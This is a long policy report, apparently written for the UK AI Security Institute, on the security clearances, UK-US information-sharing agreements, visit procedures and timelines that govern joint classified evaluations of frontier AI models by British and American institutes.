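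Access depends on nationality as well as vetting. A British citizen with a second nationality can normally see an ally's SECRET material without that ally's prior approval, provided there is no conflict of loyalty. Someone who is not British usually needs the ally's written approval, even with a valid SC. Under the stricter guidance for TOP SECRET material, access should be limited to people who hold only the nationality of one of the two countries involved. A dual British and French citizen at AISI who holds DV and works on British TOP SECRET material could therefore be refused access to an American TOP SECRET file.

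The guidance is version 1.5, from March 2020, and the government does not appear to have published a replacement. The 2021 vetting guidance repeats the rule about SC and DV, but it replaced a different document, from 2016, and does not apply to civil servants, who make up most of a government institute's staff. UK Security Vetting's *International Personnel Security Clearances* also repeats the rule. The policy's web page, the Cabinet Office's *International classified information* (2018), has no withdrawal notice. The Government Security Group's *Exchanging classified information internationally*, last updated in August 2025, introduces the subject but does not include a newer text.

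Parts of the 2020 guidance are out of date. For example, its list of security agreements omits Hungary, although the government has since published the *UK Hungary Agreement Protection Classified Information* (2026). The guidance also states that it is only for government security officials, so a newer version could be in use without having been published. AISI can plan on the SC and DV rule, but it should ask the UK National Security Authority to confirm it before sending anyone to Washington.

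### The missing CONFIDENTIAL tier

Britain has no level between OFFICIAL and SECRET, so it generally protects an ally's CONFIDENTIAL material as if it were SECRET. A British reader needs SC clearance to see it, and the document is stored in the same kind of container as British SECRET papers.

An American CONFIDENTIAL report keeps its American marking in Britain. British officials do not re-mark an ally's documents unless they add classified material of their own, and the document can then carry both countries' markings. If AISI stamped the report SECRET, the next reader might think the Americans considered its disclosure more damaging than they do, and an American cleared only to Confidential might be refused a document from their own government. The 2020 guidance warns British organisations against asking an ally's staff for a Secret clearance to see the ally's own CONFIDENTIAL material.

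Because of the missing tier, an uncleared British researcher would still need an SC to review a benchmark that US officials had lowered from SECRET to CONFIDENTIAL. To include her, they would have to produce an unclassified version.

### Supervised access does not extend to allied material

British rules allow someone with only a BPSS to see British SECRET material under supervision in exceptional cases, and an SC holder can occasionally see British TOP SECRET material in the same way. For example, a manager might let an SC-cleared evaluator read one British TOP SECRET page in a secure room while a colleague with DV sits beside her.

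For international material, SC holders are limited to SECRET, and the guidance makes no exception for occasional or supervised reading. A manager therefore cannot let an SC holder read an American TOP SECRET page. This is easy to get wrong, because the evaluator, room and supervisor could all be the same as when the evaluator read British TOP SECRET material. The claim that SC covers some TOP SECRET material is true inside the British government, but it would mislead someone planning a joint review.

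### Sensitive material that is not classified

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information the US government creates or holds that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. The UK's OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE marking looks similar but has a different test. British officials apply it when they do not intend to publish the information, a hostile group or the media would be interested in it, and a leak would probably do moderate damage.

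A report on how to get around a model's safeguards might be CUI at US CAISI because the law protects the company's trade secrets in it. At AISI, a similar report might be OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE because publication would help attackers. The copy of its test results that the developer keeps on its own computers is not CUI unless the information came from the government or the developer produced it on the government's behalf.

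Access to CUI or OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information does not require national security vetting, although British staff must pass BPSS or something equivalent. Under the 2020 guidance, allies treat plain OFFICIAL information as unclassified, though they should not publish it or pass it on without consent. British officials must add the prefix "UK" to anything marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE before sending it abroad. Because each government may wrongly assume that the other's staff understand its markings, it would also be sensible to write on the document who may read it and whether the developer may see it.

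CUI is also different from RESTRICTED, a classification that some other governments use below CONFIDENTIAL. Britain protects allied RESTRICTED material with its OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE controls plus some extra rules, such as approved encryption. The UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) requires British staff who think a RESTRICTED marking is wrong to consult the government or international organisation that owns the information. The US has no RESTRICTED level, so treating every CUI document as RESTRICTED would add work without meeting any American requirement.

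### Intelligence compartments and polygraphs

A compartment is a further restriction on who may see particular intelligence, often because the material could reveal how an agency obtained it. For instance, a benchmark might contain a technique that the National Security Agency learned by watching a foreign hacking group. The group would change its methods if it found out, so the agency could limit the benchmark to 50 named people. A Top Secret clearance alone would not give anyone else access.

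Britain uses codewords for a similar purpose. Under British rules, SECRET codeword material requires an enhanced SC and TOP SECRET codeword material requires DV. But approval for a British codeword does not give anyone access to an American compartment, because the US agency that controls the information decides who sees it. Compartments can contain SECRET material too, so an evaluator with an SC should check for additional markings before concluding that her clearance is enough.

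Some US intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, require their staff to take a polygraph, but the British list of checks does not include one at any level, even enhanced DV. A British evaluator with DV will therefore normally have no polygraph result. Whether she needs one depends on the agency and the compartment. AISI should ask at the start, because ClearanceJobs reports that polygraph backlogs already delay American applicants.

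Access to nuclear weapons information is handled separately. The checks for a Q clearance are similar in depth to those for DV, but DV does not give access to American Restricted Data.

### Two versions of the same benchmark

Suppose the five classified tasks in the joint cyber evaluation described earlier are marked SECRET, with no compartment, and AISI chooses an evaluator whose only nationality is British and who holds a valid SC. Under British rules, her SC is enough, without DV or an enhanced SC. AISI then has to settle only acceptance, release and a place to work.

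If AISI chose the Canadian engineer instead, it would first have to get SC clearance for her, and she may not have lived in Britain long enough to qualify. Even with SC clearance, she would usually need written US approval because she is not British.

If the tasks are instead TOP SECRET and belong to an intelligence compartment, the first evaluator's SC is too low, even if a DV-cleared colleague supervises her. She needs DV, which took three to six months by the 2021 estimate. The agency that controls the compartment must then approve her by name, and it may ask for a polygraph. If it refuses, her DV is still valid, and she can still see American TOP SECRET material that is outside the compartment and that the US agrees to release.

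Timing may be the hardest part. The 2021 estimate puts SC vetting at about a month and DV at several times that. The longest early-access period the June 2026 order allows is also about a month, so someone whose vetting starts when a model arrives can't expect to see the classified tests before release.

AISI also cannot vet a large pool of people speculatively, because the 2020 guidance requires each person to have a genuine and confirmed need for classified access. This could create a deadlock in which US officials won't discuss a benchmark until someone has DV, and UK officials won't vet anyone until there is a benchmark to see. The simplest solution is to give DV to a few evaluators whose regular work already involves UK TOP SECRET material, such as intelligence on state hackers. That work would give them a confirmed need, and AISI could nominate them when a US test came up.

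## The agreements that let one government rely on the other's clearances

An American official who gives a SECRET file to a British evaluator relies on British vetting. The main basis for doing so is a general security agreement between the UK and US dated 14 April 1961. Its text does not appear to be public, so its contents have to be inferred from later documents and similar agreements. A separate 1958 agreement governs nuclear weapons information. Neither agreement entitles an AI evaluator to see a particular file.

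### What a general security agreement promises

In a general security agreement, two governments promise to protect each other's classified information to comparable standards. Under the US terms, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *International security requirements*, each government must give the other's information substantially the same protection as the other does. Each must also accept limits on using that information or passing it on. However, the agreement "does not commit governments to share classified information", and it does not authorise US officials to release any.

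Britain's agreement with Portugal shows how such promises work. The two countries signed it in September 2025, and it was not yet in force when the UK published the text that December (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2025). It would apply if, for example, Portugal gave AISI classified hacking tasks, marked SECRETO, for testing an AI model.

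- **Protection:** AISI would have to protect the tasks as it protects UK SECRET material.
- **Use:** AISI could use them only to test that model. It would need Portugal's written consent to try them on another.
- **Sharing within government:** AISI could pass them to another British government body that had a need to know and could protect them properly.
- **Sharing outside government:** AISI would need Portugal's written approval to show them to anyone else, including a company.

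The last restriction could complicate AI safety work, because evaluators usually want developers to fix the problems they find. If AISI found a flaw using Portugal's tasks, it could not describe those tasks to the developer without asking Portugal first. The agreement makes an exception for contractors, but a developer that had only lent AISI a model would probably not qualify.

The promise of secrecy also has limits, since each government need only take "all reasonable steps" within its own laws to prevent disclosure. If someone made a freedom of information request for the tasks, Britain would have to notify and consult Portugal before deciding what to release. Leaking the tasks could also be a crime in Britain. The UK government's 2020 guidance cites section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it an offence to make a damaging disclosure of confidential information obtained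 from another state.

Under the agreement, only people with an appropriate "Personnel Security Clearance" may see SECRETO material. The agreement defines this clearance as a finding by either government that a person is eligible, so a British evaluator's SC meets the condition without any Portuguese vetting.

She would still need a reason to see the tasks. Portugal could also mark them "UK/PRT EYES ONLY", which limits access to people whose only nationalities are British or Portuguese. This marking would exclude an evaluator with British and French nationality, even if Portugal had no objection to his clearance. The agreement does not require either government to share anything, so Portugal could accept every clearance at AISI and still withhold the tasks.

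### The 1961 agreement between the UK and the US

In March 2000 the defence minister John Spellar answered a request from the MP Robert Key to place a copy of the 1961 agreement in the House of Commons Library. According to Hansard (2000), Spellar replied that the agreement was classified and that neither government could publish it without the other's consent. The two governments were discussing this, and he promised to write to Key when they had finished. The outcome does not appear to be public.

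Classifying such an agreement is not unusual. US regulations allow contractors to consult classified general security agreements when their work requires it. According to the regulations, the US does not list its partners because some have asked for confidentiality.

The UK and the US have repeatedly built later agreements on their 1961 security agreement. However, the British government's 2020 guidance lists eight countries with which Britain has a general security agreement in force, including France, Germany and Japan, but not the United States. A security officer at AISI who relied on that list might wrongly conclude that no UK-US agreement exists.

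One of these is a 2002 agreement on research into detecting chemical and biological weapons. Its text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005), requires both countries to store, handle, transmit and safeguard classified information under the 1961 agreement. According to the text, the governments have amended the 1961 agreement and in 1984 added an Industrial Security Annex, which presumably deals with contractors.

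The US and UK governments' *Implementing Arrangement Pursuant to the Treaty*, written for a later treaty on defence trade, also mentions "implementing arrangements" under the 1961 agreement. These would normally set out the working procedures, such as how one side confirms a clearance to the other.

The Netherlands has published an arrangement of this kind, the *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990). In it, the Dutch defence minister and the US Department of Defense set out procedures for carrying out a general security agreement that their governments had made in 1960. If the British arrangements follow the same pattern, the 1961 agreement could cover AISI because it is between governments, but the procedures for using it would have been written for defence ministries.

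The rule on sharing information with third countries is older than the 1961 agreement. Records published by the US State Department show that by about 1950 each country was expected to get the other's consent before giving a third country information that came from the other or from both, though it could freely release what was entirely its own. The policy made some exceptions for Commonwealth countries, including Canada. A joint AI evaluation would produce information that comes from both countries, so if the same principle still applies, neither institute could give its classified findings to a third government without the other's agreement.

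Because the text is unpublished, an outsider cannot check several points that matter to AISI:

- how the agreement defines classified information;
- whether a British department that receives American information may pass it to another department, as the Portuguese agreement allows;
- which agencies may use the implementing arrangements;
- what restrictions it places on people with a second nationality;
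- what the governments have changed since 1961.

AISI can put these questions to the UK National Security Authority. The first two are probably the most urgent. If the National Security Agency sent British intelligence a classified assessment of a model, AISI would need to know whether it could read the assessment without asking the Americans for permission.

### The 2011 note on British clearances

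The clearest public statement that the US relies on British clearances is an August 2011 diplomatic note from the US State Department to the British Embassy in Washington. It covers access to "defense articles", the legal term for military items and related technical data that the US controls under its arms-export rules. The State Department wrote that employees with "appropriate security clearances issued by the United Kingdom Government" may be given access to classified defence articles, in accordance with the 1961 agreement.

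The note confirms that American officials may accept a British clearance without repeating the vetting, but it leaves the decision to them and does not specify which clearance is appropriate for which level. It also covers only defence articles. A frontier model built for the public would not ordinarily be a defence article, but a set of classified hacking tasks might be, depending on how US officials treat them under the arms-export rules. If the tasks are not defence articles, AISI would have to rely on the 1961 agreement itself.

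Under the note, the State Department also accepts BPSS, Britain's pre-employment check, but only to meet the screening requirement in section 126.18(c)(2) of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, an American arms-export rule. The requirement covers certain employees, and the note focuses on those who have a second nationality or come from a third country. BPSS does not count as a clearance, which the passage on classified articles requires separately.

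In its note, the State Department understood that BPSS gave employees access to British secret material, but Britain now allows this only in exceptional cases. Someone who read only the note could therefore overestimate what a BPSS-checked researcher may see.

The note is not legally binding. The State Department proposed that the note and Britain's reply record an understanding, with neither "intended to be binding under international law". If an American agency refused a British evaluator with a valid SC, Britain could cite the note in a complaint but could not claim that the refusal breached it. The 1961 agreement would be a stronger basis for a complaint, although an outsider cannot tell how strong.

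### Nuclear weapons information

The US Code of Federal Regulations allows Restricted Data, the core of nuclear weapons information, to go to another country only under an "agreement for cooperation". An ordinary general security agreement is not enough. The same rule applies to Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. Britain and the US signed their agreement, usually called the Mutual Defence Agreement, in July 1958.

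The 1958 agreement limits when a government may share information and how the recipient may use it. The consolidated text, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, requires the government that owns the information to decide that cooperation will promote its own defence and security without unreasonable risk. The exchange must also serve one of the agreement's purposes, such as defence planning, training, or assessing what a potential enemy could do with nuclear weapons. The recipient may use the information only for defence plans in the interests of both countries, unless the agreement authorises another use or the governments agree on a civil one.

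The governments amended the agreement in July 2024. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), the changes include:

- a statement that the purposes of exchanging information include "support of nuclear threat reduction capabilities";
- explicit provision for exchanging controlled unclassified information, as long as it relates to the nuclear work;
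- a definition of classified information that includes British material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE;
- the removal of a December 2024 deadline on transfers of nuclear materials and equipment.

The copy presented to Parliament was marked as not yet in force, so anyone relying on the new wording should first confirm that the amendment has taken effect.

The first change matters most for AI because "threat reduction" seems to cover testing whether a model could help a terrorist group build a nuclear weapon. The amendment does not define the term or mention AI, so the two governments would have to decide whether such a test qualifies.

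The agreement also has a Security Annex. In a 2004 message reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the US president told Congress that an earlier amendment had extended some transfer provisions for ten years and revised the agreement's wording, mostly in the annex, to match current practice on personnel and physical security. The detailed rules on who may see the information are therefore probably in the annex, so an evaluator should not assume that the SC and DV rule for ordinary classified material is enough.

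The 1958 agreement becomes relevant to an AI evaluation if a British researcher needs Restricted Data to judge the model's answers. For example, a model might describe a weapon component in convincing detail, and only someone who knows how real components work could tell whether it was right. An evaluation does not fall under the agreement merely because it is about nuclear weapons, since the researcher could ask a model textbook questions about fission without using any protected information.

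A model's answer can itself be difficult to share. Under the US rules, people with access to Restricted Data must submit anything that might contain it for a classification review, even if it comes from published sources. Suppose an American evaluator with this access gets a model to produce a plausible weapon design. She must send the transcript for review even if the model assembled the design entirely from public web pages. If the reviewer finds Restricted Data in it, the transcript can go to AISI only under the 1958 agreement, even though AISI might be able to get the same answer by entering the same prompt.

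US CAISI could not give a British colleague access to Restricted Data, because only the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the defence department and NASA can grant access to the Restricted Data they are responsible for. AISI would probably have to work with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, and would presumably need the British Ministry of Defence to make the arrangements. If the joint test showed that the classifier had missed something, AISI could not explain the problem to Anthropic staff who were not authorised to hear it.

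### Whether civilian AI institutes can use these agreements

The 1961 agreement probably covers AISI and US CAISI, at least on the British side. There is some doubt because most of the public documents about it concern weapons, defence companies or military research, while AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office and US CAISI to the Commerce Department.

According to the UK government's 2020 guidance, the Cabinet Office negotiates general security agreements, which are legally binding treaties that apply to every department. The Ministry of Defence negotiates defence security arrangements, many of which are memoranda of understanding. These contain similar promises but protect only defence information that the participants exchange with each other and with defence contractors. If Britain had only a defence arrangement with an ally, AISI could not assume that it covered a classified evaluation of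 a commercial AI model.

The 1961 agreement appears to bind the whole of each government. Its parties are the two governments, not their defence ministries. The UK Government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020) describes each British department or agency as responsible for approving its own facilities under the 1961 agreement. The 2002 agreement on detecting chemical and biological weapons, which applies the 1961 rules, put the US Energy Department in charge on the American side.

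The two countries have also exchanged classified information on subjects closer to AISI's work. A 2004 agreement covers science for protecting critical infrastructure and for other "Homeland/Civil Security Matters". In 2012 the governments exchanged notes, published by the UK Government, to change the agreement's terms on classified information. None of these documents mentions AI, but together they make it unlikely that the US could refuse to deal with AISI just because it is a civilian body.

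In the US, civilian agencies already use some of the defence department's security system. *Agency Agreements*, an archived US list of departments that receive industrial security services from the Secretary of Defense, includes the Commerce Department. These services help protect classified information held by contractors. They would be useful if US CAISI hired a company for classified testing, but Commerce's inclusion on the list does not show that US CAISI has a procedure for sending its own classified findings to London.

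This may not matter much for the hacking tests, because AISI would request the classified results from the National Security Agency, and defence bodies like the NSA have the most experience with these agreements. A classified report that US CAISI wrote itself might be harder to obtain, because CAISI's staff may never have sent one to an ally.

Despite the UK National Security Authority's overall role, each department must protect the foreign material that it and its contractors hold. AISI would therefore need the US government to release the information and its own department's security adviser to approve the arrangements for protecting it.

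The table compares the agreements and arrangements that might apply to a joint AI review.

| Agreement or arrangement | What it covers | Who it applies to | Legally binding? | Does it cover a developer's unclassified secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US agreement of 1961 | Classified information | Both governments, probably including civilian departments | Probably; the text is unpublished | Probably not |
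| UK defence security arrangements | Classified defence information | Defence ministries and defence contractors | Often not | No |
| US note of 2011 | Access to defence articles | Employees in Britain with suitable screening or clearance | No | Only if they are defence articles |
| UK-US agreement of 1958 | Nuclear weapons and military reactors | Both governments | Yes | Only if they relate to that nuclear work |
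| UK-US agreement of 2002 | Research on detecting chemical and biological weapons | Both governments, led by the US Energy Department and the UK Defence Secretary | Yes | Yes, within that research |

### Protecting a developer's unclassified secrets

General security agreements do little to protect the evidence that AI evaluators exchange most often. The Portuguese agreement protects information only if one of the governments has given it a security classification. A developer's notes on its safeguards could be valuable to a rival or a criminal, but the agreement would not cover them just because the company considered them secret.

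The position can change when a government writes its own document. Under the Portuguese agreement, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE counts as a British classification level. If AISI summarised the developer's notes in a report with that marking and sent it to Lisbon, the agreement would protect the report. A report sent to Washington might not be protected, because the US has no equivalent classification. AISI would need the developer's permission to send the report, whatever its marking.

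The 2002 agreement contains the kind of clause AI institutes could use. It protects information as "business-confidential" if the owner could profit from it or gain a competitive advantage, the information is not publicly available, and the owner has not previously released it without requiring confidentiality. A recipient organisation may show the information to appropriate employees and government personnel, and to contractors if the parties expressly agree. The organisation needs written consent to disclose it to anyone else.

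Those terms would suit a developer's safeguard notes fairly well, and they do not require anyone to hold a clearance. But the agreement covers research on detecting chemical and biological weapons, not testing whether a model would help someone make one. The two governments would need to write similar terms into an agreement on AI, or keep relying on each developer's contracts with the institutes.

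US officials could also put the developer's information into a classified report and send it to AISI under the 1961 agreement. This would protect the information, but AISI would need a foreign disclosure decision to receive the report and cleared staff to read it. The Canadian engineer, who could have studied the original notes under AISI's contract with the developer, could not read the report.

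## Getting a named reviewer accepted by the other government

Before an AISI evaluator can attend a classified meeting in the United States, the British government has to tell the US government that she holds Security Check (SC) clearance, in a formal statement called a security assurance. Showing proof of the clearance herself is not enough. For a visit, the British Embassy in Washington normally gives the assurance along with a request that sets out where she wants to go and what she wants to discuss. American officials ask for 21 working days to process the request, or about four weeks, which is almost all of the 30 days that the June 2026 order gives the US government with a model before it is released to trusted partners.

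Suppose AISI wants to send the evaluator from the earlier example, who holds a valid SC and has only British nationality, to study the National Security Agency's five SECRET hacking tasks and an unreleased model's results on them. Her vetting is finished, so the remaining work is mostly getting the right officials to send and approve the right forms. AISI can do much of this before the model arrives.

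### What an assurance covers

Under the UK government's 2021 guidance, a foreign security authority can check an existing British clearance by sending the UK National Security Authority a Personnel Security Clearance Information Sheet. The guidance does not cover civil servants, so AISI should ask whether this form works for its own employees.

The assurance does not release any information. According to *Visits and Personnel Exchanges*, a chapter of an older US defence handbook, a visit request carries the assurance, lets American officials decide what they will disclose, and authorises the visitor to receive classified information on her government's behalf.

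### A British evaluator visiting a US site

The public rules are clearest for sites that belong to the US defence department, which includes the National Security Agency. The Department of Defense's *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (2005) requires both sponsorship by the visitor's government and an assurance before she can see anything classified. Together with the handbook and DCSA's *FAQs — International Operations*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, it gives roughly this procedure:

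1. AISI finds a host at the US site and agrees with them what the evaluator needs to see. "The five tasks and the model's results" is a better description than "AI cyber risk", because officials have to approve particular information.
2. AISI's security staff confirm that her SC is valid and that she needs the information for her work.
3. The British Embassy enters the request in the Foreign Visits System, an American database, at least 21 working days before the visit.
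4. An American visit office passes the request to the site and to officials with authority over disclosure. They decide whether the information may be released, whether she has a need to know, and whether the site can host her securely.
5. The visit office sends its decision to the embassy. An approval authorises the site to disclose the information specified in the request, within any limits the officials have set.
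6. The embassy gives the site's contact officer at least 72 hours' notice of her arrival, not counting weekends and holidays. She brings photo identification and the number of her visit authorisation.

The National Security Agency may do some of this differently, because the 2005 directive required it to set up its own system for foreign visitors, consistent with the general rules. AISI should therefore ask its host which office handles the request before the embassy files anything.

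According to the handbook, a visitor invited by an American defence official does not normally need to submit a complete visit request, as long as the official tells the visit office. The visit office must still obtain an assurance, and a disclosure official must still approve the information before the invitation goes out.

Approval to read a document does not include permission to take it home. Under the handbook, the evaluator cannot ask her host for a copy and must request one through the embassy. She also should not carry classified files from London herself. If a visitor brings a SECRET disc to a contractor's site outside government channels, DCSA requires the contractor to report it.

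#### Visits to a contractor

Some classified testing might take place at a company that works for the US government. There the embassy can receive three different answers, which eCFR sets out in the rules for contractors:

- **Approval:** The US agency specifies the level and scope of what the company may disclose. The company can still decline to host the visit.
- **Denial:** The agency gives its reasons to the British government and the company. The visit can go ahead, but only to discuss information that is already public.
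- **No decision:** The agency declines to rule because the visit does not support a US government programme. The company can still share classified information if it has an export authorisation and has heard that Britain provided the assurance.

The third answer, which officials call "non-sponsored", makes the company responsible for getting export approval. It is easy to mistake for a refusal.

The company must not tell a foreign visitor how much access officials have approved or what limits they have set. An evaluator's host may therefore answer detailed questions about four tasks but change the subject when she asks about a fifth. She should agree the agenda in advance through the embassy, because she may not be able to find out during the visit why her host won't discuss something.

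#### Visits to US CAISI

US CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has its own rules for access by foreigners. The department's *Foreign Access Management* separates "visitors", who have access for up to 14 days in any 12 months, from "guests", who have it for 15 days or more. A visitor's sponsor needs to give only 24 hours' notice, but someone must escort or observe the visitor throughout. A guest needs a US citizen as sponsor, 30 calendar days' notice and a senior official's endorsement.

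These are the best published figures for AISI's own staff, because they apply to government employees as well as contractors. The days add up over the year, so an evaluator who makes three five-day trips to US CAISI becomes a guest on the third trip.

The Commerce rules cover access to buildings and computers, not classified information. The sponsor must take reasonable steps to keep foreign visitors away from classified, proprietary and other non-public material. With an approval under these rules, the evaluator could attend an unclassified meeting about test methods. For a classified meeting, she would also need an assurance and a disclosure decision. AISI should ask US CAISI which office can arrange them.

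### An American evaluator visiting AISI

The same steps apply in the other direction. AISI agrees to host an American evaluator, the US government gives an assurance about her, and British officials decide what she may see. For a US CAISI employee, the Commerce Department's security office would presumably send the assurance, either through the US Embassy in London or directly to the UK National Security Authority.

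She may not need an assurance. AISI's 15 private hacking tasks are unclassified, so AISI can show them to her on its own authority. She would need an assurance if AISI wanted to discuss classified British intelligence on the hackers those tasks imitate. Some governments also want a formal request for any visit to a government site, so she should check with AISI even if the meeting is unclassified.

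The UK does not appear to publish a lead time for visits by US government employees. DCSA's published procedure handles only contractors' requests to go abroad, so a US CAISI employee who sent her request there would lose several days before learning that DCSA could not process it.

The British lead time for contractors' visits is less certain than it used to be. In 2020, DCSA's *Outgoing Classified Visits Process* listed 45 days for the UK, plus five business days for DCSA's own work. DCSA's newer *Outgoing International Visits* gives no separate British figure. It states that countries typically want at least 30 calendar days, again plus five business days, and can change this without notice. A contractor should plan for 45 days until DCSA confirms that Britain accepts less.

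A contractor's request for a classified visit must also name a contact at the Ministry of Defence or another British government sponsor. DCSA won't accept the request more than 90 days before the visit. DCSA confirms ordinary clearances up to Top Secret, but according to the 2020 page, the agency sponsoring the contract must confirm access to compartmented intelligence. Someone whose work involves both could have only one of them confirmed in London.

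### Contractors and their buildings

An assurance about a government employee normally covers only that person, because their department is responsible for its own security. If a contractor will handle classified material on the company's premises, those premises also need a facility security clearance, often called "List X" in Britain.

Suppose AISI hires a British cybersecurity company to help analyse the five tasks. If the company's staff read the results only at a government site, they need personal clearances, but the company's office does not need to be cleared. If the company wants to keep the results in its office, American officials can ask the UK National Security Authority or another British security authority to confirm that the office is cleared. According to the UK government's 2020 guidance, governments give these assurances directly to each other, and Britain does not issue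 certificates that a company could show instead.

Britain will clear a company's office for American work only if the foreign authority behind the contract asks for it. Bringing in a reviewer from an AI testing company that has never handled classified material could therefore take much longer than bringing in an AISI employee with the same personal clearance.

The company's security officer starts the visit request and sends it to the British authorities, who pass it on. The 2020 British guidance advises contractors to allow 20 working days, but the Americans want 21 from the time the embassy files the request. A company that followed the British advice would therefore be late even if the British authorities passed the request on immediately. It should ask them how long their part takes and add that to the 21 days.

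A US company that relies on a British company's facility clearance must also have it verified again every year, according to DCSA's *Limited Access Authorizations (LAA) for Non-U.S. Citizens*. A facility assurance obtained for one joint evaluation may therefore be out of date by the next.

### Choosing between a visit, a secondment and an LAA

A visit suits most shared reviews. A secondment gives the two teams more time together but needs a more formal agreement. A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) is for a non-citizen whose skills a US project urgently needs, so it does not fit someone who represents AISI.

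| | Visit | Secondment or exchange post | LAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it suits | An AISI evaluator who needs to see particular evidence | An AISI researcher who will work inside an American team | A British specialist working for a US contractor |
| Usual length | Up to 30 days, or repeated visits over about a year | Months or years | Until the project ends |
| Highest level | Whatever her clearance and the disclosure decision allow | Whatever her clearance and the agreement allow | SECRET |
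| Main advantage | Quickest if she is already cleared | Daily contact with the people who run the tests | Lets a US project use rare foreign expertise |
| Main drawback | Covers only the information in the request | Limits on what she can report home | Slow, and tied to one project |

#### Secondments

The British and American institutes have intended to try "personnel exchanges" since their partnership began (Campus Technology, *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks*, 2024). The usefulness of an exchange would depend on which American body hosts the researcher and what she may tell her colleagues in London.

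The defence department distinguishes liaison officers from exchange officers. A liaison officer represents her own government and may receive only information that the US has approved for release to it. She can take part in a joint programme but does not work as a member of the host's team. An exchange officer does a job for the host and does not represent her government. Under the handbook, the host must not use her as a "conduit for exchanging technical data" between governments.

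AISI would probably want a role between exchange officer and liaison officer. As an exchange officer, its researcher could help the National Security Agency design better hacking tasks but could not brief AISI on how they worked. As a liaison officer, she could pass on what the Americans released but might not be present when they worked out why a model had failed. If AISI mainly wants to compare results, a recurring visit may be more useful than either role.

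AISI staff may also be ineligible for these assignments, because the 2005 directive defines both kinds of officer as officials of a "foreign defense establishment" and AISI is a civilian body. The directive requires a legally binding international agreement for the assignments, so the two governments might have to write a new one instead of using an existing defence programme. According to the handbook, setting up a new liaison programme requires 90 days' notice, and filling an existing post requires 45.

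A secondment to US CAISI would avoid the defence rules, at least for unclassified work. CAISI is part of NIST, which had about 3,200 visiting associates and 2,800 employees in early 2026, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). The article also reported that NIST planned to limit non-citizens to three years, including time already spent there. In March, NIST's acting director told staff that there was no ban on foreign associates and no time limit, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. A one-year secondment would have fitted within the planned limit, but AISI should get the current rule in writing before a researcher moves.

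#### Limited Access Authorizations

The US grants Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) only in rare cases, when a person has unusual skills that a US government contract urgently needs and no American who is cleared or could be cleared is readily available. A defence security checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways adds that the person must not represent a foreign government. An AISI evaluator sent to examine American test results on Britain's behalf would fail that condition.

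An LAA might suit a British expert in industrial control systems who works for an American company testing models for US CAISI. To get one through DCSA, the company would have to:

1. obtain a written decision that the information may be disclosed to her, or an export licence from the State Department;
2. have the senior official responsible for the contract endorse the application;
3. send DCSA the application with proof of her citizenship and a certificate of her British clearance, if she has one;
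4. get approval for a plan to control which technology she can reach;
5. start a full investigation once DCSA approves the application.

An LAA allows access only up to Secret, but it requires as thorough an investigation as a Top Secret clearance. For contractors in 2026, the whole Top Secret process took 243 days on average. Non-citizens cannot get temporary access while they wait, so if the company requested an LAA when a model arrived, it would probably be granted months after the model's release.

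An LAA also excludes nuclear weapons information, intelligence, and anything that US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country. If the National Security Agency built its hacking tasks from intercepted messages, the expert might not be able to see those tasks even if they were only SECRET. Her access ends when the project ends. If she moves to another contractor, the new company has to justify her access again.

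### Nationality

Each country normally vets its own citizens, and it can give assurances only about people it has vetted or whose clearance it accepts. This is simple for an evaluator whose only nationality is British, but harder for an institute like AISI that recruits from all over the world.

Britain would usually let a colleague who is a British-French dual national with SC clearance see American SECRET material, if he has no conflict of loyalty. But American officials still have to approve any visit he makes to the US, and they could object to his second nationality. AISI should disclose it at the start, since his host may otherwise learn of it from his identification at the gate.

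If the tasks were TOP SECRET, his French nationality would probably rule him out even if he held Developed Vetting (DV). AISI would do better to send someone else than to spend several weeks of a short review arguing for an exception.

The Canadian engineer at AISI poses a different problem, because it is unclear whether Canada or Britain should vouch for her. The 2005 US directive requires sponsorship by the visitor's own government, which is Canada's, but she would be travelling on British business. Under the 2020 British guidance, a person's home country usually does the vetting, though the host country occasionally does. If she holds a Canadian clearance, Canada could give the assurance. If she gets British SC clearance, Britain could try to give the assurance, but it would usually need written American approval before she saw anything.

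Officials might also have to approve the tasks for release to both Britain and Canada. Before AISI names her in a request, it should therefore ask which government will give the assurance, whether the Americans will accept it, and whether the information may go to a Canadian citizen.

The 2005 directive does not count an AISI researcher with both British and American nationality as a foreign national, but she would be visiting on behalf of the British government. Under the defence handbook, Americans who represent an international organisation may receive only information that the US has approved for that organisation. Her case is similar, so she should expect to see only what the US is willing to give Britain.

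### A timeline for the 30-day window

Suppose a developer gives the US government a model on a Monday (day 0) and plans to release it to trusted partners on day 30. The table shows the earliest day that different reviewers could start if nobody files a request until the model arrives, there are no public holidays, and officials finish on time.

| Reviewer and purpose | Notice or processing time | Earliest day |
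|---|---|---|
| AISI evaluator making a short unclassified visit to US CAISI | 24 hours | 1 |
| US contractor making an emergency visit to the UK | 10 business days in total | 15 |
| AISI evaluator with a valid clearance visiting a US defence site | 21 working days | 29 |
| AISI researcher spending 15 days or more at US CAISI, unclassified | 30 calendar days | 30 |
| US contractor visiting the UK, using DCSA's typical figure | 30 days plus five business days | About 38 |
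| US contractor visiting the UK, using the 2020 figure | 45 days plus five business days | About 53 |
| AISI evaluator who first needs an SC, visiting a US defence site | About a month, then 21 working days | About 60 |
| AISI evaluator who first needs DV, visiting a US defence site | At least three months, then 21 working days | About 120 |
| US government employee visiting AISI | No published figure | Unknown |

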